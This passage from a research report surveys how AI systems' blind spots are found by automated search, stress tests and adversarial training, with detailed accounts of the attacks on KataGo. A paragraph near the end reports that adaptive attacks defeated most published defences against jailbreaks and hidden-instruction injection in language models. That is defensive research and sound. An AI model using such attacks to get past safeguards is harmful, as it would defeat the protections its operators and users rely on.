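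Developers can also build a requirement into training. For a requirement that can be measured, D'Amour and Heller suggest training on altered copies of the data, pretraining on other data, or adding knowledge about cause and effect. General-purpose methods have had less encouraging results. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used seven collections of datasets to compare methods designed to help models work on new kinds of data. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, did as well as the best of these methods.

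A narrower requirement can work but have side effects. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes further training of two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on examples with misleading cues. As the share of such examples in the training set rose, both models became more accurate on types of misleading cues they had not trained on, but less accurate on ordinary images.

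## Methods that search for failures before deployment

Each stress test in the 2020 study checked a behaviour that somebody had already thought to question, such as accuracy on pixelated images. Search methods automate part of that work by using a program to generate thousands of inputs and keep those on which the system fails. They find failures easily, but it is much harder to tell which of these failures matter and how many others remain.

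### The search loop

Most of the methods repeat the same steps:

1. Choose a space of inputs, such as every angle from which a camera could see a bus.
2. Propose an input from that space.
3. Run the system on it.
4. Decide whether the answer is wrong.
5. Use the result to propose a more promising input, and return to step 3.

Guiding the search matters when failures are rare. If one input in 100,000 causes a failure, random sampling takes 100,000 runs on average to find one. A guided search can take fewer runs if it measures how close each input comes to failing, for example by how far the classifier's confidence in the right answer has dropped. Gradient attacks search this way among slight changes to a single image.

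The hard part of searching for failures is usually deciding whether the system's answer is wrong. One 2026 tool tries 10,000 altered versions of each starting image, so 100 starting images produce a million versions. A person would need almost 1,400 hours to label them at five seconds each. Software testers call a rule that replaces this person an "oracle", and all the common oracles have weaknesses.

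| Why the tester can call the answer wrong | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The tester built the scene | A program draws a bus, so the answer should be "bus" | The drawn bus may be unrecognisable |
| The answer should not have changed | Repainting the car ahead should not make a driving system accelerate | The change may alter the right answer too |
| Several systems should agree | Two classifiers label the same image differently | They may all make the same mistake |
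| The outcome is plainly bad | A simulated car hits a pedestrian | No driver could have avoided it |
| Another model judges the input | A model that answers questions about images reports that the glasses are still there | The judge has blind spots of its own |

### Familiar objects in strange poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Michael Alcorn and colleagues used a renderer, the kind of program that draws video-game scenes. They placed 30 three-dimensional models of everyday objects in front of a virtual camera and varied six numbers, three for the object's position and three for its rotation. ImageNet classifiers that readily recognised the objects in their usual poses misclassified them in 97% of the space of possible poses.

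The 97% figure counts every pose equally, so a school bus seen from underneath has the same weight as one seen from the kerb. It measures how much of the pose space is dangerous, not how often a camera would encounter those poses. An overturned bus is rare, but a driving system badly needs to recognise it correctly.

Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, a Google network, 99.9% also fooled AlexNet and 99.4% fooled ResNet-50. Much of this overlap could arise by chance, because a second network that fails on 97% of all poses would share about 97% of the first one's failures even if their errors were unrelated. Alcorn and colleagues' retraining result is more informative. When they added failing poses to the training data, the network improved greatly on the objects used for retraining but only a little on objects left out.

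Random poses were enough here because failures filled most of the space. In *SADA* (2020), Abdullah Hamdi, Matthias Müller and Bernard Ghanem of KAUST, a Saudi university, tried a guided method. They sampled scene settings at random, kept those on which the system did worst, and trained a generator to produce more like them. They tested it on a vehicle detector, a self-driving car in a simulator and a racing drone. The settings included the viewing angle and lighting for the detector, and described the shape of the course for the drone. The generator produced failures more consistently than random sampling did. It also gives engineers a group of related failures to inspect, whereas an ordinary search returns one at a time.

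### Checking one answer against another

A metamorphic test is a broader form of the contrastive test. Both compare a system's answers to an input and to an altered copy of it, but a metamorphic test can check any relation that should hold between the answers, not only that they match.

Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun applied this to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars* (2019). Apollo uses a laser scanner that returns more than 100,000 points per frame, and it looks for obstacles only within a region of interest around the road. Zhou and Sun added random points outside that region. A few stray points there, which an insect or dust might cause, should never make an obstacle on the road disappear, so the software should report at least as many obstacles as before.

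| Points added outside the region | Frames in which the software reported fewer obstacles (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

These failures occurred in one component, on single frames. A complete car combines several frames and other sensors, so it may recover an obstacle that it loses for a tenth of a second. The relation can also miss failures. A frame passes if the software misses the same obstacle both times, or if it loses a real obstacle and reports a false one. Still, a disturbance of only ten points in 100,000 exposed the fault, and finding it required no labelled frames.

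### Several changes at once

A lane detector may work in fog and with motion blur separately but fail when both occur together. The number of combinations to test grows quickly as kinds of change are added. Three kinds, each at six levels of severity including "none", give 6³ = 216 combinations, and a fourth raises the number to 1,296.

Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, test only combinations of at most two changes and predict the results for the rest. They call this "tomography" because it reconstructs the full space from simpler views. For each combination σ that they test, they measure r(σ), the share of labelled inputs that the model still classifies correctly. If changes acted independently, testing each one alone would be enough. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for three changes, the predicted score for all three together would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

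Because changes often interact, the tool trains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the measured results. Of the 216 combinations, the tool measures the 91 with at most two changes and predicts the results for the 125 with three. It also stops each test early once the score settles.

Arif and colleagues tried this on five models, which classified handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, detected objects in driving scenes, and judged whether two questions meant the same thing. They then ran every combination to check the predictions. They report an aggregate error below 7%, using 60–80% fewer model runs. But the error reached 10.9 percentage points for one model in the region where all three changes were at severity 3 or above, which contains only predicted combinations. Testers most need accurate figures there. Measuring a modest number of three-change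 combinations improved the predictions, and anyone using the method for a safety decision should probably do so.

The tester also has to list the changes in advance. If nobody lists glare, the tool predicts nothing about glare.

### Neuron coverage and what replaced it

Programmers often measure how much of a program's code their tests execute, since a test can't reveal a bug in code it doesn't run. In 2017, Kexin Pei, Yinzhi Cao, Junfeng Yang and Suman Jana applied this idea to neural networks in *DeepXplore*. They defined neuron coverage as the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input.

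DeepXplore tests several networks trained for the same task. It alters an ordinary input, for instance by changing the lighting in an image or adding small dark patches, until one network's output differs from the others' and previously inactive units respond. In one example, two steering networks turned in opposite directions after the program darkened a road scene. DeepXplore found thousands of such differences across 15 networks.

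The comparison with code is limited because a unit in a network responds by degrees, whereas a line of code either runs or does not. A faulty line is also faulty whenever it runs, but a network's wrong answer can come from familiar units in an unfamiliar combination. Summarising earlier experiments, Arif and colleagues write that higher coverage does not necessarily go with finding more errors, and that trying to increase it often produces unnatural inputs.

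In *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, Duan, Che and Yang (2026) compare their own tool, BayesWarp, with a coverage-guided tool called ADAPT. On ResNet-50, with the same budget of 10,000 alterations per starting image, ADAPT activated 37.9% of the units and found about 2,840 failures, while one version of BayesWarp activated only 29.7% but found about 5,600. The pattern was similar on the other networks, but the comparison comes from BayesWarp's developers.

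#### How BayesWarp searches

BayesWarp first estimates how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's output. It keeps the most influential tenth of the pixels, draws boxes around them, and confines all changes to those boxes. It then lays a coarse grid over the area, at most four cells by four, and searches for how much to change each cell, blending the changes smoothly between cells. The search therefore adjusts only a few numbers instead of the 150,528 pixel values in an ImageNet photograph.

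The search picks a wrong category as its target. Let t be the classifier's confidence in that target and o its confidence in the original answer. The score to maximise is

λt − (1 − λ)o, where λ = t/(t + o).

The search used by Duan and colleagues maximises t − o, where t is the confidence in the new answer and o is the confidence in the old one. They present λ as a weight that gradually shifts the search from weakening the old answer to strengthening the new one. But substituting λ gives (t² − o²)/(t + o), which equals t − o, so the emphasis does not shift.

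A second, statistical model, trained on the alterations tried so far, predicts a score μ(u) and an uncertainty σ(u) for each proposed alteration u. The program compares 32 candidate steps and takes the one with the largest μ(u) + σ(u), so it favours alterations with a high predicted score or high uncertainty. After reaching its search limit for one target category, it starts again with another.

#### What the failures amount to

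Duan and colleagues tested BayesWarp on six classifiers of older designs, using 100 correctly classified images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. BayesWarp changed the classifiers' answers for every starting image from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for 33–49% of the MNIST digits.

They also measured how much the guided search contributes by replacing it with random sampling. The number of failures found fell by 95% on all six networks. Each random count is 5.0% of the guided count to the last printed digit, for example 237.6 against 4,752.0 and 280.2 against 5,604.2. Six separate measurements would be unlikely to agree so closely, so I would put little weight on the exact size of the effect.

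The larger problem is the oracle, the rule for deciding whether an answer is wrong. BayesWarp counts any change of answer as a failure, which assumes that the altered image still shows the same thing. Duan and colleagues checked this with CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers, and found that 71.3% of the failing images remained highly similar to their originals while 7.3% had drifted far from them. But high similarity in CLIP does not establish that a person would still see the same object. The experiment therefore shows that the classifiers' answers are unstable, but not what share of the changed answers were errors.

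### Likely failures in simulation

Driving and flying systems fail through sequences of events, so testers often need to search for a sequence rather than a single image. Adaptive stress testing does this. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a new aircraft collision-avoidance system. At each step of a simulated encounter, the search chooses disturbances, such as sensor noise or a pilot's response, to try to cause a near collision.

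Adaptive stress testing looks for the *most likely* sequence of disturbances that ends in failure, because a search free to choose any disturbance would find absurd ones. It scores each sequence by adding up log p(d) over all the steps, where p(d) is the probability of the disturbance d under a model of normal conditions. If the run ends safely, it subtracts a large penalty, which is larger the further apart the aircraft stayed. Because the penalty shrinks as the aircraft get closer, it can guide the search towards a failure before any has been found.

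For example, if a sensor's error at each step follows a normal distribution, an error of k standard deviations has e^(−k²/2) times the probability density of no error. A single error of four standard deviations therefore multiplies the density by e⁻⁸. Ten consecutive errors of one standard deviation multiply it by e⁻⁵, which makes them about 20 times as likely. If both sequences cause a collision, the search will rank the run of small errors higher, and a tester might never have thought of that sequence.

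Later researchers applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Anthony Corso and colleagues reported in 2019 that it tends to find accidents the car could not have avoided, and to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. They changed the scoring to favour accidents in which the car was at fault and sequences unlike those already found. This helped, but it required a definition of fault, which people dispute in court after traffic accidents.

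### Photographs that a model gets wrong

Failures found in rendered and simulated scenes may not occur in real pictures. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues showed in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) that ImageNet classifiers also fail on real ones. They gathered photographs of objects from 200 ImageNet categories and kept 7,500 that a ResNet-50 misclassified, a collection they named ImageNet-A. Nobody had altered the photographs, so they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, despite the paper's title.

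ResNet-50 fails on these images by construction, so its score on them is uninformative. But DenseNet-121, which the researchers did not use for the filtering, classified only about 2% of them correctly, compared with about three in four ordinary ImageNet images. If the two networks' errors had been unrelated, filtering by one would hardly have lowered the other's score. They evidently share blind spots, which limits the use of disagreement between networks as an oracle.

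A collection like this becomes less useful over time because it contains only photographs that one 2015 design, ResNet-50, got wrong. Later models do much better on them, and their remaining errors may lie in photographs that the filter discarded because ResNet-50 got them right.

### From single errors to failing groups

Ten thousand failures found near one photograph may all have the same cause. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish a wrong answer from the fault behind it. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, they compare 15 ways of selecting test inputs and count both individual errors and clusters of similar errors, assuming that each cluster reflects one fault. Designers likewise need a description of what the failures have in common, such as "white dogs", rather than a folder of misclassified pictures.

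Domino, which Sabri Eyuboglu, Maya Varma and colleagues published in 2022, automates that step for an existing collection of labelled images. It uses a model such as CLIP, which represents images and sentences as points in a shared space and places each image near sentences that describe it. Domino groups the images by their position in that space, their correct label and the classifier's answer, so that images are grouped together if they look alike and the classifier makes the same mistake on them. It then uses the phrase closest to each group as its description.

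To measure how well this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with a known failing subgroup, using photographs, medical images and medical time series. Domino identified the subgroup in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the cases where they tested descriptions, it named the subgroup exactly 35% of the time. The best method available therefore missed nearly two-thirds of the blind spots, even though all of them were known to exist and were of a kind the researchers had thought of.

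A classifier trained on real photographs may also have blind spots that nobody planted, so if a method reports "dogs on sofas", it is hard to tell whether that is a false alarm or a real blind spot. Plumb and colleagues, whose definition of a blind spot opened this report, avoided this problem by using synthetic images made of simple shapes, which let them plant several blind spots in one classifier and know the complete list. How well the methods found these blind spots depended on how many there were and which features defined them. Plumb and colleagues' own method, which first reduces each image to a point in two dimensions, matched or beat the others in many of the tests, including some on real photographs.

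All such methods can only group the images they receive, so they cannot reveal that the classifier fails on white dogs if the collection contains none.

### Tests made by generative models

Image generators can get around that limit by making the missing pictures. Two systems from 2026 use such generators to identify which features a model relies on.

#### Changing one feature of a face

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) describes a tool that tests image classifiers using StyleGAN, a generator that builds a picture from 9,088 adjustable numbers. Many of these numbers control a single visible trait, such as the height of the eyebrows. The tool changes one number at a time and measures the classifier's score. If the score falls by at least 40%, the tool sends the original picture, the altered one and a map of the difference to a vision-language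 model, which answers questions about images. The tool uses this model to check whether the change affected the thing the classifier is supposed to recognise. If the change did not, the classifier is using a shortcut.

Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers that decide whether a person is wearing glasses: a ResNet-50 and a transformer with a pretrained core. They chose the transformer because earlier work reported that it resisted misleading cues. On the held-out test, the ResNet-50 was 99.70% accurate and the transformer was 99.17% accurate. For the ResNet-50, 65% of the influential traits had to do with glasses, compared with 41% for the transformer, which also responded to face width and lighting.

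These percentages measure reliance, not error, since a classifier can lose 40% of its score and still answer correctly. They also depend on the judging model. Chen and colleagues compared several judging models with 1,069 answers from 69 people. Most matched people closely on whether a picture still showed glasses, but the models did worse at judging whether a change concerned the glasses, which is the judgement the percentages depend on.

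Retraining the last layer of the ResNet-50 partly on the generated pictures raised its accuracy on other generated pictures from 93.5% to 100%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. Since the same generator made both sets of generated pictures, the result doesn't show that the classifier improved on real faces.

#### Repainting the car ahead

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written requirement. One example, from Virginia's driving code, is that the car will not accelerate if another vehicle is ahead of it in the same lane and within 10 metres. The rule does not depend on the other vehicle's colour, so changing that colour should make no difference.

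An expert supplies a tree of irrelevant features. For example, "vehicle in front" branches into type and colour, and colour branches into black, green, blue and a blank for anything not listed. An image-editing model changes one feature and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. If the system breaks the requirement, a vision-language model describes how the edited picture differs from the original. The program groups similar descriptions and uses the most common ones as features in the next round. It found teal this way, although no one had put that colour in the tree.

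Mozumder and colleagues tested three systems: a network that controls a car in a simulator, a detector for traffic cones and pedestrians on an experimental NASA rover, and a network that finds big rocks in pictures of Mars. For each requirement they took 100 images on which the system behaved correctly and made ten edits of each.

| Edit | Requirement | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead becomes green | Do not accelerate | 39.7% |
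| Vehicle ahead becomes blue | Do not accelerate | 11.3% |
| Vehicle ahead becomes a truck | Do not accelerate | 10.5% |
| Vehicle ahead becomes a green truck | Do not accelerate | 25.5% |
| Different lighting | Do not steer left out of the leftmost lane | 29.1% |
| Different traffic-light pole | Do not steer left out of the leftmost lane | 26.7% |
| Different lighting and pole | Do not steer left out of the leftmost lane | 51.3% |
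| Dust storm on Mars | Find the big rock | 2.4% |

The results for combined edits are relevant to the tomography method. If the lighting and pole edits acted independently, together they would produce a failure rate of 48%, close to the 51.3% observed. The same calculation gives 46% for a green truck, but the observed rate was 25.5%, well below the rate for green alone. The combined effect is therefore predictable for some pairs of edits but not others, and a tester could not have told which from the two pairs themselves.

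On average, 16.3% of the tests failed. This average excludes combinations of requirement and feature for which the first round found no failures, such as background changes for four of the driving requirements, so it does not measure the systems' overall reliability.

Some of the failures may also come from invalid pictures, in which the edit has removed the situation that the requirement describes. Other models judged 93.4% of the pictures valid. If the remaining 6.6% were all failures, they would account for about two fifths of the 16.3% that failed. Mozumder and colleagues inspected samples from the worst category by eye and concluded that the automatic check had been too strict. But they counted as valid some pictures in which the green traffic light was not clearly visible even before editing, and a car's failure to accelerate in those pictures is hard to count as a fault. The colour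 result is more convincing, because an editing artefact would probably affect green and blue cars alike, yet green caused more than three times as many failures as blue.

### Invalid inputs, imperfect simulators and unfound failures

Automatic validity checks can discard the worst images, but they don't establish whether a particular image is valid. Arif and colleagues scored altered images with a standard measure of realism and found pairs with the same score in which a person could identify one image but not the other. They leave the choice of threshold to experts in each application. A team that intends to act on a failure should have someone look at the image, which is feasible for a few dozen groups of failures even if it isn't for a million individual ones.

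Simulators can produce both false failures and false passes. A detector may fail on a rendered pedestrian because the skin looks like plastic, or pass every simulated test because the simulator doesn't model dirty lenses. In 2020, Daniel Fremont and colleagues repeated simulated scenarios on a test track with a real autonomous car. About 60% of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than 90% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. They ran only a small number of scenarios. The agreement is good enough to justify using simulation to choose track tests, but not to replace them.

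The number of failures a search finds is a poor guide to how often a system will fail in use. The 39.7% for green cars is a share of edited pictures, which do not contain green cars in the same proportion as roads do. Estimating a failure rate requires a random sample of the conditions of use, and searches are deliberately not random.

A search does not show how many failures it has missed. When new failures stop appearing, the system may have few left, the search may be stuck in one region, or the remaining failures may lie outside the space it covers. One way to estimate the total is to search twice and compare the results, as ecologists do when they trap animals twice to estimate a population. Suppose that one search finds 40 blind spots, a second finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second search found half of the first one's 40, so its own 50 may be half of the total, which would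 then be 100. This calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that every blind spot is equally easy to find. Real searches often share datasets, image generators and judging models, so both tend to find the easy cases and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate also leaves out blind spots outside both search spaces, which neither search can find however long it runs.

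## Whether stronger systems have fewer blind spots

The higher a classifier's held-out accuracy, the smaller the share of ordinary inputs that its blind spots can cover. But high accuracy does not show how the classifier handles inputs that almost never appear in ordinary data, and an opponent who can choose the inputs can use these however rare they are.

As systems improve on average, their blind spots may eventually disappear, or may only become rarer and harder to find. Games provide unusually clear evidence on this question. The final score shows which player failed, so the tester needs no separate oracle. Game programs can also be far better than any person, so their failures can't be explained by a lack of overall skill.

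### Simulated athletes that fall over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked programs that control simulated humanoid robots. The programs had learned by self-play, which means that each played against versions of itself or its training partner. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers stopped the runner's learning and trained a new blocker against it for less than 3% as many time steps as the runner had trained.

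The new blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner fell over without any contact. This blocker won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for the ordinary one.

To find out why, the researchers showed the runner a fixed, typical starting position in place of the blocker's real position. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the strange blocker, although it lost 78% against the ordinary one. The runner had therefore been losing because it could see the strange blocker. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the losses.

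The attack did not always work. In simulated sumo, a player who falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the adversary, but against two other victims the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. The adversary also won far less often when both players had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the victim received fewer numbers describing its opponent's joints (15 instead of 24), though a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple.

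Retraining the runner against the strange blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then repeated the attack on the retrained runner, and the new blockers won at least as often as the first had, but by lying down and tripping the runner instead. Retraining had apparently stopped contorted bodies from confusing the runner, which makes the result more encouraging than the win rates alone.

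### The attack on KataGo

The simulated athletes played below human level, so their failures might have reflected poor skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the promising moves. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

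The researchers trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights. An untrained adversary would never beat the finished program, so training started against an early, weak version and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

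The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer play. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, this adversary lost every game.

Researchers ran the attack again on the repaired version of KataGo and produced a second adversary that wins in a different way. It sets up a small group of stones that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. Then it slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. A human player with a few months' experience might see the capture coming, but KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

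| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Games | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last setting takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search does help. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a correct move in eight of ten positions where it had made its losing mistake at 1,600. But adversaries trained against deeper search learned to set longer traps. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost at a million visits per move.

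#### A weak player that beats a strong one

Although it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, the adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its training took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, so it was not simply a better program.

People can copy the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and won 14 out of 15 against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs that even the best human players almost never beat. Several programs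 therefore misjudge ring-shaped groups in general, not just in one lucky sequence of moves.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness before their work. A targeted search found a failure that years of heavy use had not exposed, probably because such rings are very rare in normal play.

The same experiments provide some evidence about the effect of skill. They included two simple opponents, one that played random moves and one that kept to the edge of the board. Without search, a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game to both. The finished network did better, although the edge strategy still won 45% of games when KataGo played black. With a search of only four visits per move, both networks became much harder for these opponents to beat. Further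 training and a little search removed most of the crude failures, but the ring trick still worked.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set a small share of its training games (0.08% at first) to start from positions with ring-shaped groups. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network, even though the network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

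In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives their results and the earlier one from Wang and colleagues. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research organisation FAR.AI's account of the work.

| Defended program | Type of attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the fresh adversary |
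|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 network, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 network, with more such training | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 network, with still more | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| New network of a different design (transformer) | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

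In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one in return, but that capture would repeat an earlier position, which Go forbids. The input to KataGo's network directly marks such forbidden moves, so the network had the information it needed.

In each round of the nine-round defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits, each new defender usually beat every adversary it had already met. The final adversary still beat the final defender in 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although it was trained with only 26% as much computing as the defender. Another adversary, which was not part of these rounds, was trained with less than 5% as much computing as the defender. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

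These ring attacks differ in the size of the ring and in the stones inside it. A person would find the differences slight and each version about equally easy to defend against. The networks evidently learned to handle the rings they had seen without learning the general rule.

The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, whose small filters might have trouble tracking connections around a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program using a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It lost 78% of games to a new adversary. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, though a much deeper transformer might still do better. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself has no opponent that uses the trap.

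#### Later repairs

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer blocks within one network. Playing from 24 openings that already contained a ring, this mixed network lost to the original adversary in 23.91% of games, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. However, nobody trained a new adversary against the mixed network, and a new one might win more often. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but 78% to a newly trained one, even though it searched far more deeply against the new one.

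Tseng and colleagues also suggested training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this idea in the fighting game *Street Fighter*. Programs trained against a population were generally harder to exploit than one trained in a single-player setting, but a newly trained opponent eventually beat each of them more than half the time.

The pattern also occurs outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut the attack's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A new attacker then found a weak point in another part of the input.

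### Image classifiers: large gains on unusual photographs

Progress on natural images has been much better. In 2021, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, with ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet. The two were equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a better held-out score could not explain any difference between them on other images.

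| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 (a new test set imitating the original) | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet objects | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The ImageNet-A comparison overstates CLIP's advantage because the collection contains only photographs that a model closely related to ResNet-101 got wrong. The ObjectNet and sketch results don't have that problem, and CLIP's gains there are still very large. A year later, Google's CoCa model reached about 90% on ImageNet-A. The preference for texture over shape has also shrunk. Google reported in 2023 that ViT-22B, its network with 22 billion weights, chose shape in 87% of images where shape and texture conflicted, compared with 96% for people and roughly 20–30% for typical earlier networks.

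"Scale" here mostly means more varied data. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues trained different kinds of models on different datasets and concluded that CLIP's advantage came more from the variety of its training images than from the captions or the training method. A larger network trained on the same narrow data would probably not improve as much.

Stronger systems can still be vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Chengzhi Mao and colleagues found in 2022 that changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 reduced CLIP's average accuracy to below 10%. New abilities can also bring blind spots that older classifiers lacked. Because CLIP had learned to read, it labelled an apple "iPod" when somebody stuck a handwritten note with that word on the fruit.

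### Simple questions about pictures

Vision-language models failed some very easy tests in 2024. Four of that year's leading models averaged under 60% on one of them, BlindTest. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) describes the BlindTest tasks: counting how often two lines cross, naming a circled letter, following a coloured path on a subway map, and deciding whether two circles overlap. The pictures are plain drawings, so a model cannot guess the answer from context.

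Some of these failures disappeared quickly. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reproduces four models' answers to seven example questions from a test. Claude 3 Sonnet got all seven wrong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released about three months later, got all seven right. Seven examples are weak evidence, however, and the newer model still missed about a quarter of the questions on the full test.

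Later, harder tests show the same kind of weakness in newer models. BabyVision, published in January 2026, has 388 questions that depend as little as possible on language and cover tracking lines, telling similar shapes apart and judging positions in space. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model of late 2025, scored 49.7%, while adults averaged 94.1%. Developers have since released stronger models, so this score does not show the limit of what such models can do.

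Strong expectations cause a related failure. In one example from the survey, an older model described someone as skating "on an ice rink" when the floor was wooden parquet. In 2025, An Vo and colleagues tested leading models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a dog with five legs or a shoe with four stripes instead of the usual three. The models counted correctly in only about 17% of these pictures. They evidently relied on what such things normally look like. This is the same kind of shortcut as using grass to recognize cows, and more training on ordinary pictures would tend to strengthen it.

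### Irrelevant sentences in a sum

Language models have a similar weakness with irrelevant information. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added remarks to school arithmetic problems that did not affect the answers. One problem asks how many kiwis someone picked over three days and mentions that five were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and by about 17 for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering.

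In 2025, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues searched automatically for distracting sentences that misled a cheaper model, then tried them on DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. One of the sentences was a remark about how much cats sleep. The additions roughly tripled DeepSeek-R1's error rate, from about 1.5% to 4.5%. This failure had therefore become rare in a stronger model, but a search could still make it more common. Neither study covers the leading models of 2026.

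More reasoning can also help against deliberate attacks, much as more search helped KataGo. In a January 2025 study, OpenAI gave o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, but some attacks kept working.

Defences added afterwards have done badly. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences meant to stop people from extracting forbidden answers from language models or hiding instructions in text the models read. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The thirteen image defences had failed in much the same way in 2020.

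### A few bugs, or an endless supply?

A comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the KataGo results, sets out two possibilities. KataGo may almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could remove. Or it may contain so many misjudgements that someone can always train a new adversary, however many the developers fix.

On the first view, scaling systems up and repairing their failures steadily removes their blind spots. The image results support this view for inputs not chosen to cause errors. Accuracy on sketches and odd photographs rose by tens of percentage points once the training data became broad enough. The simple opponents that beat KataGo's early network also stopped winning reliably as the network improved.

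The repairs to KataGo support the second view. After each of nine rounds of training on the ring problem, nearby versions of the same trick still worked, although that much training should have fixed a single bug. The December 2023 network also had the unrelated gift weakness. The defended programs were all strong players. Even the weakest, the transformer, could play at about the level of top humans when given enough search.

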